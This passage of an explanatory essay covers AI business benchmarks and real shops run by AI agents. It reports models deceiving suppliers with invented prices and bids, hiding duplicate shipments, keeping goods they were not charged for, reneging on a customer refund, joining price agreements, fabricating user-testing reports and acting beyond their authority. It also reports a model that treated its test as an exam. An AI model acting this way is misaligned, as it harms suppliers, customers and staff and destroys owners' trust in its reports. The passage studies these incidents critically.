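The winners had quite different strategies. Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while it invested, and it spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors are slower to copy. It kept revising its plans until late in the run. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers fastest, then let their number fall to zero by day 420, which would have left a real owner with a large bank balance but no customers. The scoring allows this because customers are worth nothing after day 500, although 80 days is a long time to go without subscriptions.

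### The program that beat every model

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no AI, and it ended with $15.8 million. It charges fixed prices and sells to one group of customers throughout. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It stops this spending whenever cash falls to $100,000.

The comparison favours the program. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. The program also looks up the best advertising channel for its chosen group in the simulator's own table. The agents couldn't see that table and had to infer the best channel from sales. Still, the program is an extreme case of people keeping the goal. People designed the strategy and set its limits, software carried it out, and the company made more money than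 any agent did when it had the goal to itself.

The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is about $2.2 billion, far more than any result so far. They assumed that the company wins and keeps every customer group at the highest price that group will pay, then cut the total by about half to allow for difficulties. The plan behind the estimate also starts $9.2 million of research projects on the first day, when the company has $1 million. They describe the figure as a rough guide to how much room for improvement is left, and nobody has shown that a real strategy could come close to it.

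### What three runs can show

All the runs used one random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. The simulator also draws chance events separately for each part of the business, so an agent that pays for market research discovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever it has done elsewhere. The differences between one model's three runs therefore come largely from the model itself. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol either made $11.3 million or went bankrupt in nearly the same market.

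Three runs are too few to estimate how often a model fails. If each run had been a coin toss between bankruptcy and survival, each model would still have had a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three.

| Bankruptcies in three runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models expected from coin tosses | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Models observed | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The two rows are close enough that the bankruptcy counts alone barely distinguish the models. The cash totals and survival times are more informative. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average, and a model like that would need extraordinary luck to produce Fable 5's best run. But the gap between $12.6 million and $11.3 million isn't enough to establish which of the top two models is better. With only one seed, we also can't tell whether either would do as well in a market with different customers and competitors.

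Two further experiments changed the test. In one, the company ran for only 50 days, and no model finished with more money than it started with. Chen and colleagues concluded that models are weak even at short-term goals. That may be too harsh. The best strategy over 500 days loses money for the first month, and an agent that can't recover its investment in 50 days does best by spending very little, so the shorter test may mostly have measured whether models held back on spending.

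The other experiment changed the harness, the software around the model. The researchers' own harness clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week but leaves it a file of its notes. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which were written for programmers, caused the drop. A company that tried an AI manager in the wrong software could easily conclude that the model was incapable.

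### A year of online shops

GPT-5.6 Sol looks much more dependable in a simulation where decisions bring results sooner. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops. The products and suppliers come from data on Alibaba's shopping sites, and about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of ¥1.43 million over five runs, and no other model earned more. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

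The agents' time is limited, as it was for the manager with 1,500 proposals a week. A working day has 600 simulated minutes. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes and messaging suppliers takes 30, so an agent that investigates everything has no time left to sell. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but ranked in the middle on profit.

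Most models also failed to learn from dealing with the same people. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, Fan and colleagues found no clear sign that 16 of the 18 models got lower prices as the year went on. A human buyer who had ordered from one grower for months would normally have learned how low a price the grower would accept. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did best at this and also earned the most among the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fan and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so an outside group should repeat that comparison.

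### Vending machines and invented prices

The longest-running of these tests, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is much simpler. An agent gets $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The agent is instructed to maximize its bank balance and told that it will be judged "solely" on the balance after a year.

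Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the leading models' scores in late September and examples of how the newest ones behaved. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 behaved.

| Model | Average final balance | Deceived suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
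| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes, with made-up bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could still see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

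Agents can profit by lying to suppliers. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched it. If the machine sold 20 sodas a day, the lie would save about $2,500 over a year, more than a quarter of the model's average balance. In this test a language model plays the suppliers, which may make them too easy to fool. Fan and colleagues avoided that problem by using fixed rules to set every price and a language model only to write the suppliers' messages.

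Customers lost out too. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". The only goal it had been given was its balance, which the refund would have reduced. Most of the tested models behaved worse than a decent shopkeeper would, though a human player who knew that only the final score counted might also cheat a simulated customer.

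Deception wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without it. But an owner who trusts one model can't assume that the next version from the same company will deserve the same trust. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, though it still joined some price agreements with rival machines, and that it earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing quote. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

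Some models also suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account from November, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper that describes the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came 12th. If a model believes its suppliers are imaginary, its lies to them are weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. Good behaviour is weaker evidence too, because the model may be trying to pass the test.

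### Whether the problem is skill

On this evidence, models mostly fail at running companies because they lack the skill. They run out of cash, abandon strategies that need time to work, and learn little from repeated bargaining. None of these simulations found models unwilling to pursue an open-ended goal, and several models pursued it too eagerly.

The skill they lack involves more than one ability. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 on Vending-Bench 2, nearly twice Fable 5's roughly $5,700, but on CEO-Bench, Fable 5's best run earned more than 170 times as much as Opus 4.7's. Running a vending machine rewards steady repetition, because an agent that has found good suppliers can keep restocking. CEO-Bench rewards spending money for weeks before any of it comes back, which is more like a grocery chain's bet on fresh fruit.

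Scores have risen fast, though. On CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million. On Vending-Bench 2, the best score rose from about $8,000 for Opus 4.6 early in 2026 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which rises by $822 a month. At that pace, models would need nearly five more years to reach the $63,000 or so that the company estimates a good strategy could earn in the simulated year. They could get there much sooner, since Astra's score was already higher than the line would have predicted from Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so their results may understate what the best models can do.

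No human managers took part in the CEO-Bench tests, so nobody knows how an experienced founder would have scored. Many real start-ups have less cash after 500 days than they began with. The simulation also reduces the product to a quality score and leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Its agents never have to decide what kind of business to run. Andon Labs has started to test that in the real world with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent their own businesses, and the first businesses it listed were all losing money.

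## AI agents running real businesses

Simulators leave out much of what makes a shop hard to run, including landlords, labour law, customers who haggle for fun and the cost of the AI. Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in charge of small real businesses and told them to make a profit, but most of those businesses have lost money.

### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so its emails did not reach real suppliers.

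Claudius lost money, and Anthropic openly described its mistakes. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On a drink bought for $2 and priced at $3, that discount would cut the profit from $1 to 25 cents. After an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

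For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a record of what each item had cost and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It also added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, with a tool for setting targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Like the grocery chain's directors, Cash had the job of turning the goal of profit into bounded tasks. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, required approval of every financial decision and banned margins below 50%, but miscalculated the remaining gap to the target by about $64.

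Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that after Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and refused more than 100. A refund gives up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. For example, if the shop went from 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 to 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, the total it gave up would rise from $300 to $340, and it could still meet a target of no sales at a loss.

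The shop started to make money and had few losing weeks towards the end, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, the AI chief executive. Cash and the shopkeeper agent sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

Procedures helped more. Claudius had to look up an item's price and delivery time before quoting either, which made its quoted prices higher and delivery times longer, but also more realistic. A third agent, which only designed and sold custom merchandise, also succeeded, and Anthropic partly credits the clear division between its job and Claudius's. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers had also begun to tire of pressing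 for deals.

Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. People also stepped in when things went wrong. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anybody, offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

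### Luna's shop

Andon Labs later opened a physical shop in San Francisco. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude, and its only directive was to turn the money into a profitable business. It controls the bank account, email, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices, security cameras and staff rota. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and made offers, but the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported.

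Andon Market, a shop run by the AI agent Luna, opened in April 2026 with books, candles, games and snacks. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna ordered too many candles and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put the shop's sales after five months at about $20,000, its AI bill at about the same amount, and its remaining money at just over $60,000.

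The shop probably lost more than those figures show. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000. With $20,000 of sales, the balance should have dropped below $48,000 before Luna bought any stock or paid for computing. Andon Labs must have covered some of these costs separately, unless the staff worked far fewer hours. Including the AI bill, the loss was probably nearer $70,000, plus the cost of the stock.

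A human manager might not have saved the business. If the shop kept half of each sale after paying for the goods, it needed about $37,000 of sales a month to cover its rent, wages and AI, but it was selling about $4,000. With free AI it would still have needed about $29,000. The rent, which the founders had chosen, was a large part of the problem, but a good human manager might have noticed sooner that few people wanted the stock. Slashdot quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon.

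The same reporter tried to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, but the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him. He had to order it by phone from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The AI was the slow step in this shop, and the person at the counter had to wait for it.

### How Luna treats its staff

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It also messaged staff late at night and posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When a worker asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it from a payment account it didn't have. Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

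In August Luna became known as the first AI store manager to fire a human worker, although it only recommended the dismissal. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it for months. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

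Andon Labs had already done much of the deciding by asking that question when it did. Petersson said that the company would have intervened only if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He also said a persistent weakness of AI agents is that they often fail to act unless prompted. Accounts differ on what happened before the dismissal. Andon Labs' published logs reportedly contain repeated warnings to this employee, while the *Times* found that Luna had answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries".

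The staff have a good deal of authority in practice, because they can see the shop and Luna mostly can't. One clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room so that he can watch the sales floor. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover built into the floor. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told *IEEE Spectrum*, with an AI that has a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager. Another worker told the *Times* that she had to direct Luna, her boss.

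### Mona's café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona runs only about every half hour, to deal with emails and tasks, according to Business Today (2026), so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in.

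Mona handled hiring and paperwork better than ordering. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. Anyone who had stood in the kitchen would probably have avoided these mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

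*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the café's 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 by early June, a loss of 94% in under three months. AP had given the starting budget as a little over $21,000, so the accounts disagree on how much the café lost. Much of the money went on setting up, which any new café has to pay for, but setup costs should explain less of the later losses.

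Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the AI's computing often cost at least as much as the day's takings. If ten customers spent 80 kronor each, the café would take in 800 kronor, or about $75, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day even if the AI and the coffee were free.

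The café also seems to depend on outside money. On the day of the June visit, its balance had fallen by another 715 kronor. At that rate the money would have run out within a month, but the café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably added more. An ordinary owner would have closed the café or replaced the manager. Andon Labs has a reason to keep paying because it wants to learn what the agent does next, and it also gets publicity from the agent's mistakes.

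Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing. That seems too harsh, since a company that only wanted to advertise would probably publish fewer of its agents' mistakes. But Andon Labs does have something to sell. In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, so that other people can hand their companies to agents.

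### A start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff had no such product to sell, but he needed material for his podcast, *Shell Game*. In 2025 he founded a software company, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents, including the chief executive. The agents could send emails, chat on Slack and make phone calls. He wrote about the result in *Wired* that November.

The agents' main failing was making things up. The chief technology officer, for example, called Ratliff to report user testing that had never happened. Otherwise they mostly did nothing until something triggered them, and then they had trouble stopping. After Ratliff joked on Slack that a conversation sounded like the start of a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the $30 of computing credit he had bought.

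Ratliff's remedy was to set up meetings, with help from a Stanford student, in which each agent had a limited number of turns to speak. The company later produced a working prototype of a website where an AI agent wastes time online so that its user doesn't have to. The agents had job titles that suggested broad responsibility, but they worked best on short tasks with a fixed end. Ratliff decided what the company was for and when the agents should work.

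### Skyfall buys three companies

All of these businesses started from nothing, so they had no record under human management to compare against. Skyfall AI's plan would avoid that problem by starting with an existing business. In July 2026 the San Francisco start-up announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and let its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement. It aimed to double revenue in six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

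People would still sign the legal papers, set up the first systems and file the taxes, according to NextView Ventures, one of Skyfall's investors. Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* reported that Skyfall's technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, said people should always remain accountable to some extent. Skyfall had some reason for caution, since human players did several times better than the leading language-model agents in a theme-park simulator it published in 2025.

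In November Skyfall announced that it had bought three small digital businesses and was running them with a network of agents called Steve.

| Business | Time under Steve | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% in the last quarter |
| Second | Over two months | Revenue stable after a five-year decline, but 3% below its level at purchase |
| Third | One week | Too early to report |

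The first result is the best from any of these experiments, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution. Skyfall AI reported it in its own press release and withheld the names of the businesses. The company measured growth over a quarter, but Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before the handover. The release also gives no starting amount, and an increase from $1,000 a month to $2,277 is the same percentage as an increase from $100,000 to $227,700.

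Revenue can also rise while profit falls, as the grocer could find with her adverts. Skyfall's original goal had a number and a date, so it was more bounded than Luna's directive to make money, but on the accountants' ladder it made the AI responsible only for a revenue centre. The second business may be the more useful case, because a company that has shrunk for five years is a fair test of management. Stopping the decline would be an achievement if the effect lasts, though a new human owner who gave the business some attention might have done the same.

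Steve's limits are more explicit than those in the other experiments. Before each action, software checks the action's type, cost and effect on customers against a list of rules. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it for approval or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. Like the purchasing manager's $10,000 threshold, this limit needs to apply to the total of related payments, or a $90 refund could go out as three $30 payments without approval.

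Steve can also change its own working methods. During an update to one of the websites, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same job back and forth, partly because one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve sensibly changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes, as a human manager might have done. Skyfall AI says that changes like this must stay within the owner's permissions. But Steve has learned some of the rules that govern its actions, so the owner needs to check that no learned rule loosens one she set.

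In its press release, Skyfall calls Steve the first AI chief executive but says that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Earlier AI chief executives had smaller roles. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* describes Mika, a robot that the spirits company Dictador appointed as its experimental chief executive while human executives still made the major decisions. Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups and run them "100% autonomously". Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes less autonomy, with an owner approving the most important decisions.

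### Who kept the goal

People chose the aim in every one of these businesses, and the agents mostly chose how to pursue it.

| Business | Aim that people set | What the agents chose | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Make a profit | Stock, prices, discounts, weekly targets | Every purchase, restocking, the power to overrule |
| Andon Market | Turn $100,000 into a profitable business | Stock, prices, hiring, shifts | The lease, the employment contracts, carrying out a dismissal |
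| Andon Café | Run a café profitably and be friendly | Suppliers, orders, hiring | The agent's tools, any extra money |
| HurumoAI | Create a product | Much of the everyday work | What the company was for, and when the agents worked |
| Skyfall's businesses | Raise revenue | Daily operations, working methods | Goals, permissions, the largest decisions |

In each case people could also end the experiment, and they kept the right to change the agent's goal. This still differs from the proposed division of work, because Claudius, Luna and Mona had the open-ended goal in their instructions.

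These agents were told to make a profit but didn't pursue it very hard. Claudius gave away stock, and Luna let the shop close to give its staff time off. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The models that lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated vending business pursued profit much harder, perhaps because their instructions were stricter or because they were different models. Petersson said that more ruthless models had earned more in tests, though GPT-6 Astra was an exception. If a more ruthless model earns more in a real shop, an owner who wants more profit will be tempted to use it.

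None of these businesses had a control group. Nobody gave a human manager the same lease, $100,000 and five months, so we can't separate the effects of Luna's mistakes from those of a bad location or the ordinary difficulty of retail. The novelty of an AI manager probably attracted some customers and certainly attracted reporters, which makes the low sales look worse. The published balances also leave out the time Andon Labs' researchers spend reading Luna's messages and correcting its mistakes. A shop owner who bought such an agent would have to do that work or pay someone else to.

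Skyfall could run a better test by randomly picking two of its next five purchases for Steve to run for a year and leaving the other three with their founders. Five companies would still be a very small sample, because even if Steve were no better than the founders, both of his companies would outperform the other three one time in ten by chance.

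## Whether competition makes firms of bounded parts act as profit maximizers

Unlike Andon Labs, most owners can't afford to keep an unprofitable café open, so unprofitable firms close and profitable ones grow. Economists call this market selection. It might push a company towards ever more profit even if every person and AI agent inside it does only bounded tasks. Economists have argued about a version of this claim since 1950.

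### A test for optimizers

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a way to tell whether a system is pursuing something without finding a part of it that wants that thing. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it. One example is a team of builders with a blueprint, who will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down overnight. The category is wider than goal-directed agents and includes trees.

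The grocery chain passes this test. If the strawberry buyer quits, the head of his department hires another, and if the department head keeps missing her targets, the directors replace her. The chain can therefore keep heading for profit even though profit isn't part of the buyer's job description. But the test is easy to pass, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes it too. The ball can recover from a push but not from a fence in its way, so it helps to ask how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from.

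The test also doesn't separate bounded aims from open-ended ones, because the builders stop when the house matches the blueprint. A further test is whether the system stops at any level. Suppose a competitor closes and the chain's profit jumps from its target of $12 million to $15 million. If the managers let costs drift up until profit is back at $12 million, the chain is acting like a thermostat. Under Cyert and March's formula, with the weights used earlier and other chains still earning $12 million, next year's target would be $12.9 million. The same formula lowers the target after a bad year, so habit alone makes the chain only weakly open-ended. Any stronger pressure to keep raising profit has to come from its owners or competitors.

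It matters whether the company or the market acts as the maximizer. Flint also asks how easily someone could point a system at a different target. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can give it a new destination, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves means altering the genes in all its cells. A company is more like the robot, because its owners can vote to accept less profit for the sake of the staff. No single vote can redirect a market of many companies, so it is more like the tree.

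### Survivors who never planned it

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which firms will survive without assuming that anyone in them maximizes anything. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only those on that road would still be moving, and an observer might think they had chosen it with foresight.

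A company made of bounded agents could arrive at a profitable practice in the same way. Suppose 100 grocery chains set up purchasing agents, and in five of them a badly written rule lets the agent skip human review. If skipping review is profitable, those five chains can open more shops, and the practice spreads even though nobody decided it was a good idea.

Alchian argued that to survive, a firm needs only to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, even if every firm performs poorly. So if every chain pays for human checkpoints, the checkpoints needn't put any chain out of business. The pressure to drop them starts when one chain does so and succeeds.

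He also warned against reading too much into survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck.

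Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as a well-informed profit maximizer would, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists can treat firms as maximizers even if their managers go by habit. His claim was stronger than Alchian's because it needed survivors to do about as well as possible, not just better than their rivals. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization have claimed Alchian's essay for their side.

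### Why the survivors may not be maximizers

The economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection works only on something that lasts. If a chain made money this year by luck, opening more shops won't reproduce the luck. Winter and Richard Nelson developed this into a theory of the firm in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines, or settled ways of working such as the Tuesday strawberry order, and look for better ones mainly when profits are unsatisfactory. Selection can favour only routines that somebody has already tried, and the best of those may be far from the best possible.

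This is a good objection to Friedman, but AI probably weakens it. Routines change slowly partly because people have to learn them. A chain could give an AI purchasing agent new instructions in an afternoon, try five versions in different shops and keep the most profitable one.

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which profit-maximizing firms eventually fail. A firm fails when its capital runs out, and maximizing profit means maximizing the value of its payouts to investors, who prefer money sooner. Each extra dollar kept in the firm earns less than the one before, so above a certain level of capital, a profit-maximizing firm pays out everything extra. Because its capital never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses eventually ruins it.

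Suppose a firm gains $1 million in 60% of years and loses $1 million in the other 40%. It has $5 million, the most a profit-maximizing owner would leave in it. If she takes out everything above $5 million, the firm lasts about 74 years on average and is certain to fail eventually. If she instead takes the gain from only one good year in ten, picked at random, the firm has about a 78% chance of never failing, but she gets much less in the early years.

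Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms behave in varied enough ways, almost none of the firms that survive in the long run will have been maximizing profit, even if new maximizers keep entering the market. This undermines Friedman's argument, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about open-ended goals, because the surviving firms in the model keep more capital than their owners would ideally want, and hoarding resources is one of the behaviours AI safety researchers fear. The model leaves out takeovers, which might remove these firms, and Dutta and Radner acknowledge that including them could change the results.

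Survivors can also be more aggressive than maximizers. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, by Schaffer, showed that a firm with market power may do well by giving up some profit if this hurts its competitors more. Suppose a town has two bakers, a loaf costs $1 to bake, and the price is $7 minus $1 for every thousand loaves the two bake each week. If each bakes 2,000, the price is $3 and each earns $4,000. Neither could earn more by changing only her own output. If one bakes 3,000 anyway, the price falls to $2, and she earns $3,000 while her competitor earns $2,000. If the baker who earns less eventually closes, the one who didn't maximize her profit survives.

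So Friedman was wrong to think that the firms that survive competition are reliably maximizers. But where his argument fails, the survivors aren't content with enough. Some hoard, some attack their competitors, and some carry on with a routine until somebody finds a better one.

### How fast selection works

Even reliable selection may be too slow to matter. Suppose firms without human checkpoints produce 10% of an industry's output, and the rest keep their checkpoints and grow 5% a year. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 9. If the first group grows at a rate g, the ratio is multiplied each year by (1 + g)/1.05, so the first group reaches half of all output after

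ln 9 / ln((1 + g)/1.05) years.

| Yearly growth without checkpoints | Years to reach half of output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 232 | 464 |
| 10% | 47 | 94 |
| 20% | 16 | 33 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 |

With a gap of one percentage point, the industry would probably become unrecognizable before selection was complete, but if the gap were 45 points, a law that took a government five years to pass would come almost too late.

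Growth of 50% a year is hard to sustain for a business with buildings. A chain of 40 shops would need more than 450 after six years, each with its own site, staff and stock. A software company could grow that fast more easily, but dropping reviews alone is unlikely to be enough, because the programmers with AI tools wrote far more code and released only somewhat more software. The larger gaps in the table would arise only if AI also found customers and made things they want.

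Firms can also copy each other, which Alchian counted as part of the process. If a fifth of the firms that still had checkpoints dropped them each year, the share of output from firms with checkpoints would fall from 90% to 46% in three years, even if all firms grew at the same rate. If checkpoints disappear, I expect it to happen this way. Copying is easier to reverse than selection by bankruptcy, because a firm that regrets the change still exists and can hire reviewers again. But managers can copy a practice because it is fashionable, before anyone knows whether it is profitable.

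### What slows it down

The growth calculation assumes that customers will buy everything the firms produce. In the 50% case, the industry's total output after six years is about 2.4 times what it was, and people won't eat 2.4 times as much food. If total demand stays the same, the faster firms can grow only by taking customers from the others, which makes 50% growth much harder. If they managed it anyway, they would have half the market in about four years, because their competitors would be shrinking instead of growing.

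A firm with market power has more freedom in how it spends money. A chain that owns the only supermarket in 20 towns can afford a manager who reads supplier contracts properly, and it loses few customers by paying her. But its directors still have to want to spend the money that way, and competition from a delivery service in the next city could force them to stop.

Legal liability can make checkpoints pay for themselves. Suppose reviewing a decision at a checkpoint costs $10 and catches 80% of serious errors, and one decision in 10,000 contains an error that does $200,000 of harm to customers. Each review then prevents $16 of harm on average. If courts make firms pay for all the harm they cause, a firm that reviews its decisions has lower costs, and competition favours it. But if a firm has only $50,000 in assets, a review saves it only $4, less than the review costs. A small firm that skips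 reviews could then charge less than a large firm that does them.

A regulation that every competitor must follow removes the advantage of dropping a checkpoint, but only where it applies and somebody enforces it. Most EU states missed the deadline for their own rules on platform work, and a company that does its purchasing by software can move that work to another country.

Some customers may pay extra to buy from a business run by people. If a fifth of shoppers have this preference and keep it, shops run by people can keep about a fifth of the market however quickly the others grow. But shoppers can pay only for what they notice, and they may insist on a person at the till without ever asking who approved the contract to buy strawberries.

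These obstacles vary a lot by industry. A hospital faces strict rules, expensive lawsuits and patients who want to talk to a doctor. Small software companies often face none of these, which may partly explain why they are among the first to drop their reviews.

### The production web

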